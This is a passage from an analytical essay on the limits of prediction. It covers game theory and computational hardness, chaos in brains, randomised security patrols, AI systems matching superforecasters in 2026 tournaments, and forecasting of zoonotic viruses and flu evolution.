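The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It requires strict rationality, and the second step doesn't apply to a player who sometimes chooses the slightly worse option. It also covers only players who learn from each other's moves, whereas a superintelligence might read an opponent's messages or already know what he wants. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still see regular averages. In matching pennies, if each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads or tails, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium,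 in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

People can respond to a forecast even when the forecaster keeps it private. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. But a private forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and those actions can reveal it, as they do for Foster and Young's players. If guards always turn up where a burglar planned to strike, he will learn to change his habits.

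Computing an equilibrium can be hard too. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided players may randomise. By 2006 theorists had proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, you are given one end of a path through an enormous network and must find another end. The path must end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Finding Brouwer's fixed points is also PPAD-complete, so a forecaster could know that a correct set of a thousand published prices exists and still be unable to compute it. Nobody has proved that PPAD problems are intractable, and they would be tractable if P equals NP.

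If two players' interests are directly opposed, as in matching pennies, they can find an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table itself may be too large. The designer in the previous section who could disconnect ten of 100 machines would need a table with 17 trillion rows.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Some philosophers and physicists have looked for limits that apply to any predictor. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of Newtonian physics, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. It would need a complete and current description of itself, but recording that description would change the state it describes. Popper compared the machine to Tristram Shandy, the fictional narrator who writes his life story so slowly that he falls further behind every day. The argument concerns a machine's knowledge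 of itself, so it doesn't rule out predicting something the machine hardly affects.

In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* (2000), Wolpert proved more generally that no computer can be guaranteed to predict the future of every system outside it correctly before it happens. The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or infinite systems. It holds even if the computer is infinitely fast, and even if someone gives it the right answer in advance.

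In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) gives a simpler version of the idea. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set to a question and that later answers yes or no. If a lamp lights when the device answers "no" and stays dark when it answers "yes", the device cannot correctly predict whether the lamp will be lit. Either answer makes itself false, as a notice about the contrary employee does.

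Two devices can't both be infallible about each other either, if people can choose their questions independently. Suppose the first has to say whether the second will answer "yes", and the second has to say whether the first will answer "no". As in the game of matching pennies, the first is right only if their answers match and the second only if they differ, so one of them is always wrong. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) jokingly calls a group of such results a "monotheism theorem", because a universe can contain at most one device that predicts all the others without error.

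These theorems rule out only guaranteed accuracy on every question. A predictor could be wrong about the lamp and right about every war, epidemic and election. Wolpert's proof gives no reason to think the questions a guardian cares about are like the one about the lamp, except when an opponent can learn the guardian's answer and act against it.

### Chaos in the brain

A person may be unpredictable without trying to be, if their brain amplifies small disturbances. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Heninger and Johnson, reviews evidence that brains sometimes do this. In connected cells from a guinea pig's brain stem, uncertainty about their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Salamander and human retinas respond regularly to a slowly flashing light. Above 9 flashes per second, they respond differently to alternate flashes. Above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes,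 and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

The evidence of chaos in the whole human brain is clearest during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measurements a million times more precise would extend a forecast of the brain's exact state by only six to ten seconds. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary brain activity is chaotic or merely noisy, because scalp electrodes record millions of cells at once. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain.

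That conclusion is plausible for the exact state of every cell, but its implications for behaviour are much less clear. Someone's brain activity may be unpredictable ten seconds ahead even though she will almost certainly go to work on Monday. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from inside the brains of 20 people over 3 to 12 days of socialising, sleeping and using digital devices. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, and went through short chaotic bursts when their behaviour changed. This suggests that people may be easier to predict during an activity than when switching to another, though it doesn't show that the switches are unpredictable in principle. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis in which chaos helps the brain calculate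 probabilities, so chaos in the brain need not make people's decisions erratic.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictable people would be harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is probably true of a plan that depends on one person's exact reactions months ahead. Unpredictability offers less protection in a conversation, where the AI can observe each reply and adjust.

Large groups are often easier to predict than their members. If a million people each tossed a coin to decide whether to travel, the number of travellers would almost certainly be within 2,000 of half a million. This works only if people decide independently. In a bank run they copy each other, so one person's unpredictable choice may affect thousands of others.

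### Deterring someone who studies the defences

A guardian often faces one determined person, and population averages give little protection against him. Suppose a saboteur plans to attack either the chemical plant's control room, where he would do three units of damage, or its warehouse, where he would do one. The engineer has one guard, who stops any attack on the building he is in. If the guard keeps a fixed schedule, the saboteur can study it and attack the unguarded building.

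She should choose at random each night where to post the guard, with a 75% chance of the control room. The expected damage is then 0.75 units wherever the saboteur attacks. If she divided the guard's time equally, he could attack the control room and do 1.5 units of damage on average. She can publish the odds, as long as each night's choice stays secret. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on similar reasoning to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols.

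This schedule is right for a saboteur who will attack whatever happens, but wrong for one who fears capture. Suppose he values success at the amount of damage he does and counts capture as a loss of two units. At the warehouse he would succeed 75% of the time and gain 0.25 units on average, so he would attack. To deter him, the guard has to be in the control room on between 60% and 67% of nights, so that the saboteur would lose on average by attacking either building. If he counts capture as a loss of only 1.5 units, no schedule will deter him.

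A superintelligence could calculate such schedules for a far larger site, but the right schedule depends on what the attacker wants. Foster and Young's players lack this knowledge, and an attacker has good reason to hide it. A small mistake about his goals can have a large effect, because he switches from staying away to attacking as soon as it is worth the risk.

Deterrence also has to work repeatedly. If a determined saboteur attacks the control room on ten nights, a guard who has a 75% chance of being there each night has only about a 6% chance of stopping all ten attacks. Better predictions might improve on this if the saboteur has habits, but not if he chooses his nights and targets at random. A second guard would protect both buildings every night, even if the saboteur had studied the first guard carefully.

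## How much room is there above the best forecasters of world events?

Chaos and people's reactions to forecasts make part of the future unpredictable, but we can't infer from this how close the best human forecasters already are to the limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these forecasters are very close. In a 2025 essay, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They attribute most of the remaining error to chance in the events themselves.

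In the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues more broadly that most tasks aren't like chess. Limited computation holds people back in chess, so computers could far surpass them there. Doctors are held back mainly by what medical research has yet to discover, and faster thinking doesn't supply that knowledge.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. It argues that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the limit. By 2010 the best forecasters were superforecasters, the unusually accurate amateurs identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. This history is a good reason to distrust any claim that today's best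 forecasters can't be beaten. It is weaker evidence that they can be beaten by a large margin, because each improvement may be smaller than the last. The paper concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills are.

Sotala also denies that the existence of limits on prediction means humans are near them, and describes research that suggests why people might fall short. A 1992 comparison of professions listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the good performers, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers among the bad. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts rarely get this kind of practice, which may partly explain their poor record. Forecasting tournaments provide some of that feedback, and AI systems can get much more. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence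 now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), developers can test an AI on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then score its forecast, change its instructions and try again as often as they like.

### The Brier score

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

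In July 2026, for example, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. An AI won, so the forecast scored 0.85², or 0.7225. If a human had won, the forecast would have scored 0.0225. A single bad score doesn't show that 15% was a mistake, since events with that probability should happen about one time in seven.

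Even an ideal forecaster can have a poor score. Suppose 100 governments each face an election and, judging by the polls, each has a 70% chance of winning. The best forecast from the polls is 70% every time, which gives an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.21. A bolder forecast of 90% scores 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. But a forecaster with better information might separate 50 governments with a 95% chance from 50 with a 45% chance, and would then score about 0.15. The error of 0.21 is therefore irreducible only for forecasters who rely on the polls.

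If forecasting has a ceiling, accuracy would stop improving even as data, models and effort kept growing. Such a plateau would be stronger evidence of a ceiling if very different methods failed on the same cases, though they might all lack the same piece of information. Researchers could measure irreducible uncertainty directly if they could rerun history from the same starting point and see how often the outcome changed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, is doing something like this with Freeciv, a strategy game. The institute can reload a saved game, play it many times, and compare the outcomes with the forecasts.

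### Small gains in sport, films and family life

In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared simple statistical models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Their model for American football games used just home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, and their model for films' box-office takings used the number of screens and the volume of web searches. The markets' typical error was only about 3% lower than the model's for football and 6% lower for films. Reeves now argues that AI forecasting will level off at or slightly above the level of the best humans, because forecasts may already be close to the best possible.

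Alexander disputes this reading in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). He points out that the markets' advantage over the football model was half as large as the advantage of knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Football leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team. The best market's typical error in those games was still 13.0 points, against 13.5 for the simple model.

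In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family faced eviction. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. A model with only four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

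This is close to the pattern expected at a ceiling, but the teams could vary only their methods. They all had the same survey and could train on the outcomes of only about 2,100 families. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found that important influences were missing from the data or came after the child turned nine. A more intelligent forecaster would probably have done little better with the same survey. One who could talk to the families might have done better, but couldn't have asked them about events that hadn't happened yet.

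World politics may be more predictable than sport. Alexander calculates that the football markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while Metaculus's professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some of this difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. A correct forecast of 1% on such a question improves on 50% by almost 0.25. The comparison shows that Reeves's figures can't serve as a limit for geopolitics, but not how much forecasts could still improve on the hard questions.

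### AI systems against superforecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench uses dataset questions, drawn from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and market questions, drawn from forecasting platforms. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first named AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

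The institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams that share information do better, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. *Not So Fast* also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its questions, which suggests that the model mostly copied them.

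*The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, examined 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, its standard models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored them about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to significantly beating the price.

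Copying market prices makes a ceiling on forecasting accuracy harder to detect. If every system starts from the market price, all of them will be about as accurate as the market, whether or not anyone could do better. Good Judgment cites a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI matched the market on American interest-rate decisions but relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. Rates were cut, but the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

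Metaculus compares AI systems with its paid professionals on new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for a team of leading bots, where 0 means equal performance and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
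| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang told reporters that he had built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. According to Hindustan Times, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works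 with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. The next few seasons will test that prediction more severely. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years, but that may be too soon if accuracy levels off, because a plateau could come from irreducible uncertainty, copied prices, or faults that developers can fix. Telling the Future reports that forecasting systems still can't read some web pages that people can, which is one reason to think they haven't reached their limit.

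### Alexander's three estimates

Alexander has tried to put a number on the room above human forecasters. He uses a scale on which random guessing scores −20, Metaculus's professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He then assumes that the best possible AI would lead the best humans by as much as some earlier advance achieved. He also imagines an event that a market puts at 50% and that does happen, and estimates what probability the AI would have given it on average:

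| Earlier advance | AI's highest score | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models, from Goel and colleagues | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over human champions | 85 | 62% |

These averages make the gains look smaller than they would be. Suppose the AI could split the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one where events have a 75% chance and one where they have a 25% chance, and forecast those probabilities. Three-quarters of the events that happen would come from the first group and a quarter from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them would be 62.5%. An average of 62% could therefore mean that the AI separates likely events from unlikely ones about this well. Even an average of 54% could mean that it separates events with a 64% chance from events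 with a 36% chance.

The estimates are shaky, as Alexander partly admits. He did much of the arithmetic roughly and with help from AI, on a logarithmic scale that distorts differences. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, and one reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 40 would reduce the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5, and the ceiling in the second row from 65 to 45. For chess, Alexander multiplies the lead by three. Adding the result to Samotsvety's score gives a ceiling of 95 if the team scores 50, and 55 if it scores 40, so his figure of 85 could be far off in either direction.

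Chess is also a poor guide to irreducible uncertainty. Both players see the whole board and the rules leave nothing to chance, so a program's lead shows how much people are held back by limited calculation. A forecaster may be held back far more by missing information. Most seriously, all three estimates assume another advance as large as an earlier one, and Reeves disputes that there is room for one. Alexander himself gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans. His numbers illustrate what such a gain would look like, but they are weak evidence that it will happen.

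Profits on prediction markets show that there is at least some room above market prices. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. His profit isn't a fair measure of accuracy, because people hear about the most successful traders and not the others. An AI can also profit by checking hundreds of markets a week and finding prices that nobody else has examined carefully. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the result, since his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

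### Questions that tournaments leave out

Forecasting tournaments need clear questions that can be answered soon. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and the tournament that identified the superforecasters mostly asked about events less than a year away. Longer forecasts are harder to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term dangers to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Those results are little evidence of which group is right about the rest of the century.

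Good forecasters can also fail together when a field changes quickly. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this among a series of underestimates of AI progress. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly when the past is a poor guide.

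Someone who wants to prevent a disaster also has to forecast the effects of different actions. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were much worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. What tends to follow an action can also differ greatly from what the action causes. If governments evacuate towns only when a dam looks weak, evacuations will often come before floods without causing them. Tournament organisers write the questions for forecasters, but someone trying to prevent a disaster must think of the danger before estimating its probability.

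Skilled forecasters disagree widely about rare catastrophes. AI Futures Project mentions two groups whose estimates of the yearly risk of death from nuclear war differed by a factor of ten. It would be hard to tell from a tournament which group was better. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in a year, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. One who says 0.1% has an expected score of about 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse. In most years the disaster won't happen, and the forecaster who said 0.1% will get the better score.

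## Can new pathogens and their evolution be forecast?

Infectious diseases are hard to forecast for the same reasons as natural hazards and human behaviour. A forecaster might try to predict which animal virus will next spread among people, how a virus that already does so will evolve, or how an outbreak will grow. Missing samples are the main obstacle to the first forecast, and chance limits all three. Computation is a smaller obstacle than the enormous number of possible genomes would suggest.

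### Which animal virus will spread to people

Most new human viruses come from animals, and scientists have found only a small fraction of the viruses that animals carry. Carroll, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Building a global atlas of zoonotic viruses*, proposed the Global Virome Project to find the rest. According to *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*, the project aims to identify 99% of the animal viruses that could cause human epidemics. *Predicting hosts based on early SARS-CoV-2 samples and analyzing the 2020 pandemic* gives the usual estimate of about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses in mammals, birds and other important hosts, of which 631,000 to 827,000 might be able to infect people. Scientists have confirmed human infections with only 263 viruses.

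The estimate is very uncertain. *The Global Virome in One Network (VIRION)* puts the number of virus species that infect mammals at 40,000 or more. Estimates differ partly because researchers treat viruses shared by several animals in different ways. If 1,000 species carry 50 viruses each, there are 50,000 viruses in total when none is shared, but only 5,000 when each virus infects ten species. Gibb, Albery and colleagues (2022), in *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort*, warn that such figures keep shifting as the search for viruses speeds up.

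PREDICT, a US government programme, looked for new viruses in 35 countries over eight years. It found more than 1,000, according to *Spillover*, but SARS-CoV-2 wasn't among them. At that rate, a survey would need about 320 years to find 40,000 viruses and about 13,000 years to find 1.67 million. Cheaper sequencing would shorten these times a great deal, but somebody would still have to collect the samples, and viruses keep evolving afterwards, so there would always be new ones to find.

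Even a complete catalogue of animal viruses wouldn't identify the next pandemic virus. Suppose 700,000 animal viruses can infect people and ten of them would start a pandemic within a century. A test that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would produce a list of about 7,000 viruses, of which about one in 780 would start a pandemic.

In *Nature* in 2018, the biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that broad surveys of animal viruses would teach biologists a lot but be of little practical use, because "no amount of DNA sequencing" can reveal when or where an outbreak will start, according to KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*. They wanted the money spent on watching for infections in people. Shaman (2018), in *Pandemic preparedness and forecast*, defends maps of where pathogens are likely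 to emerge, but as a way to direct interventions and alongside more surveillance. These positions are compatible, because a map of risky regions can help a health ministry decide where to test patients with unusual fevers even if nobody can predict what the tests will find.

### How well risk rankings work

SpillOver, a public tool that PREDICT supported, scores more than 800 animal viruses on 31 risk factors. Its developers reported, as validation, that the 12 highest-scoring viruses had all already infected people. *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* (Budeski and Lipsitch, 2025) points out that eight of the factors depend on evidence that a virus has already infected people or spread among them. Nobody has that evidence for a newly discovered virus.

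They removed the eight factors and repeated the test. When one virus known to infect people and one not known to are picked at random, the original score ranks the first higher 94% of the time and the corrected score 73%, while chance would give 50%. Seven coronaviruses and a hantavirus, none of them ever found in people, replaced eight of the original top ten. Some of these may infect people without anyone having noticed, so the 73% is only a rough measure of the tool's accuracy.

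Other models rank viruses from their genomes alone, so they can be used as soon as someone sequences a sample. *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* tested its models on the 15% of virus species left out of their training data, and repeated this 100 times. This is a much fairer test, but it still measures whether a virus can infect people, not whether it will cause an epidemic. When researchers applied a genome-based ranking to viruses from rodents and shrews in southern China, a new anellovirus got the highest risk score, although most people carry anelloviruses and nobody has shown that they cause disease. The study, *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province Reveals Diverse Pathogens*, calls such tools preliminary.

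### H5N1 bird flu

The chance that a virus will cause a pandemic can stay very uncertain even when the virus is already known. H5N1 caused its first known human outbreak in Hong Kong in 1997. By late 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted about 990 human cases since 2003, nearly half of them fatal, but the virus had not begun to spread steadily from person to person. By the 3/n rule, 29 years without an H5N1 pandemic are compatible with an annual chance of up to about 10%. This assumes a constant risk, but the risk has probably changed because the virus now infects many more kinds of animal.

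In March 2024 American officials confirmed H5N1 in dairy cattle, which few specialists had expected to become hosts. Genetic analysis later indicated that the virus had entered cattle some months earlier, so it had been spreading between herds while nobody was testing them. By the end of 2025 about 70 people in the United States had caught H5 bird flu, most of them farm workers.

The main official assessments are ratings rather than forecasts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks experts to score flu viruses on ten criteria, and it has rated recent H5N1 strains a moderate pandemic risk. It cautions that this scoring tool doesn't predict pandemics. A "moderate" rating has no date or probability, so almost no later event could show it to be wrong. Statistical models for seasonal flu can't replace these ratings, because they extrapolate from how fast strains are already spreading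 among people.

### Fitness landscapes

Biologists often describe evolution as movement on a fitness landscape. Each possible genome is a location, genomes that differ at one position are neighbours, and the height of a location is the genome's fitness, meaning how well an organism with that genome reproduces. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where no change at a single position would increase fitness.

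There are too many possible viral genomes to examine them all. The SARS-CoV-2 genome has about 30,000 letters, and each can change to three others, so there are about 90,000 possible single changes. There are about 4 billion pairs of changes, 120 trillion triples and 10¹¹⁶ combinations of 30 changes. But most of these genomes wouldn't produce a working virus, and viral populations normally evolve through a series of small steps. Forecasting next winter's flu therefore only requires ranking changes near current strains, which heuristics can do fairly well.

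### Forecasting seasonal flu

WHO chooses flu vaccine strains about 12 months before the season they are meant for, because growing the vaccine in eggs takes six to eight months. In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecasts which strains will be common in that season. It multiplies each strain's present share of infections by an estimated growth factor, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The growth factor is higher for strains that people have little immunity to and lower for strains with many mutations that probably harm the virus. If a strain has a 10% share and its growth factor is nine times that of the rest, the model forecasts a 50% share a year later.

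The model predicted growth for 93% of the groups of related strains that grew over a year. A model that always predicted growth would score 100% on this measure, so the figure alone is weak evidence that the model forecasts well. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024) describes later versions that add case counts and laboratory measurements of immunity but still forecast no more than a year ahead.

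Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, tested whether anything predicts which individual mutations will take over. The best predictor was how common a mutation already was, as expected if mutations made no difference to the virus. In that case, a mutation with a share of 30% would have a 30% chance of taking over. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* (2024) offers an explanation. A new strain spreads because few people are immune to it, but it loses this advantage as more people catch it and become immune. In the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, mutations that were becoming more common mostly continued to do so.

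A forecast can be useful for designing vaccines even if it doesn't identify which mutations will spread, because a vaccine strain only needs to resemble future viruses. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that a measure of how quickly a branch of the virus's family tree is splitting was little help in predicting which mutations would spread, but could be used to pick strains that resembled future viruses.

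Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, measured how much the forecasts suffer from late data. Laboratories take about three months on average to publish the sequence of a flu sample. The study compared forecast and actual populations of H3N2, the fastest-changing type of seasonal flu, by the average number of differences in one surface protein:

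| Forecast made | No delay in sequencing | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months ahead | 6.45 | 6.77 | 6.78 |
| 6 months ahead | 4.44 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| 3 months ahead | 2.91 | 3.32 | 3.85 |

Instant sequencing would reduce the error of a 12-month forecast by only 5%, so missing samples are not the main problem. Forecasting six months ahead instead would reduce the error by 26%, and mRNA vaccines could make this possible because they are faster to produce. The model can only change the shares of viruses that already exist, so even with a perfect estimate of how well each will do, it leaves out mutations that occur after the forecast is made.

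### What AI has added

VaxSeer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model trained on protein sequences to estimate how common each flu strain will become. A second model estimates how well antibodies from a candidate vaccine would recognise each strain. Gordon reports in *MIT researchers develop AI tool to improve flu vaccine strain selection* that VaxSeer's choices would have matched the circulating H3N2 viruses better than the WHO's in nine out of ten past seasons. For H1N1, the other main type, VaxSeer did at least as well as the WHO in six out of ten.

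If VaxSeer were no better than WHO, it would win nine or more times in ten only about 1% of the time, so the H3N2 result is probably not luck, though the H1N1 result could easily be. Both results come from past seasons and rely on laboratory measures of how well the vaccine matched circulating viruses, since nobody can observe how many illnesses an unused vaccine would have prevented. Flu vaccines do have room to improve. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025) reports that between 2012 and 2021, American flu vaccines were on average less than 40% effective against illness that led to an outpatient visit.

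Another protein model, PLANT, places flu strains on a map according to how differently antibodies recognise them. *Integrative modeling of seasonal influenza evolution via AI-powered antigenic cartography* used it to show that vaccine strains are often far from the strains in circulation. It also found that antigenic change sped up when the virus's global circulation was disrupted, so a model fitted to normal years may be wrong during such disruptions. *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence* (Turner, Pattinson and colleagues, 2026) found that the mutations behind past major changes in H3N2 were nearly always on a short list that could have been drawn up from earlier data. Such a list helps vaccine designers prepare, but it doesn't show which mutation will become dominant or when.

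The Arc Institute's Evo 2, the best-known genome language model of 2025, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants as a safety precaution. The model is poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses because of that choice, so its poor performance doesn't show that these effects can't be learned.

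### EVEscape and the surprise of Omicron

Strain-tracking models work only once a virus has been spreading for a while. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) describes EVEscape, a model that needs only sequences of related viruses and the structure of the protein concerned. It multiplies three estimated probabilities: that a mutated virus would still function, that antibodies can reach the changed part, and that the change would stop them from binding.

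Thadani and colleagues trained EVEscape on coronavirus sequences from before 2020 and examined the top tenth of its predicted mutations in the part of SARS-CoV-2 that antibodies most often target. By May 2023, half of these mutations had appeared more than 100 times in the pandemic. The figure was 46% for predictions from laboratory experiments with patients' antibodies, conducted 17 months into the pandemic, and 24% for an earlier computer model. EVEscape's top tenth also included 66% of the most common real mutations, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice of the same size.

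These are good results, but EVEscape did not predict when mutations would appear. In December 2020 only 3% of its top predictions had appeared, and it gave no indication of which would come first.

When scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021, its spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, had more than 30 changes. Many people had expected the next major variant to descend from Delta, then the dominant one, but Omicron's closest known relatives dated from mid-2020. It had evolved for more than a year without anyone sequencing an intermediate form, perhaps in a patient with a very long infection, in a place with little testing, or in an animal. Models that extrapolate from strain frequencies therefore had no earlier data on it. Thadani and colleagues found that most of the relevant mutations in the major variants had high EVEscape scores, but a list of likely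 single changes didn't show that so many would appear together.

More samples would have helped if Omicron's intermediate forms were circulating among people. If Omicron instead evolved in one patient, researchers would have had to find that patient, and luck partly determines whether such a virus spreads to the wider population.

### Replaying evolution

Biologists can measure the role of chance in bacteria, because they can freeze a population and restart it later. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. He fed them glucose, but the liquid also contained citrate, which this species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat the citrate. None of the other 11 has done so in tens of thousands of generations since.

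Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages. Some of the restarted populations evolved the ability again, but only those from about generation 20,000 or later. An earlier, inconspicuous change had apparently made the later one more likely. An observer at generation 10,000 with a complete record of the bacteria's genomes would have had little reason to expect bacteria in one flask, and not the others, to evolve the ability to eat citrate.

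The outcome depended on the conditions as well as history. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues found that many populations evolved citrate use within 100 generations when it brought a more immediate advantage. Evolution can be repeatable when selection for a trait is strong, which may be why mutations that evade immunity are easier to list in advance than entirely new abilities.

### Peaks that evolution can't reach

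Artem Kaznatcheev's *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) studies landscapes in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. With K = 2 or more, finding a peak is complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If, as theorists believe, some PLS problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, then no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on all such landscapes.

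A landscape with a single peak can also cause this difficulty. Kaznatcheev describes such landscapes, where a short uphill path to the peak always exists but a population that takes uphill steps at random needs a very long time to reach it. In 2019 he extended the result to populations that always take the steepest uphill step, according to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026).

A forecaster therefore can't assume that a virus will reach the best nearby genome, even if she could compute which one that is. But the same obstacle also limits the virus. It concerns where evolution ends, whereas vaccine designers need to know its next few steps. Like other worst-case results, it may also reveal little about natural landscapes. The fitness of Lenski's bacteria was still rising after 50,000 generations, which fits the theory but has other possible explanations. The 2026 review calls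 the question underexplored. Human immunity further complicates forecasts for viruses because it keeps changing the landscape.

### The course of an outbreak

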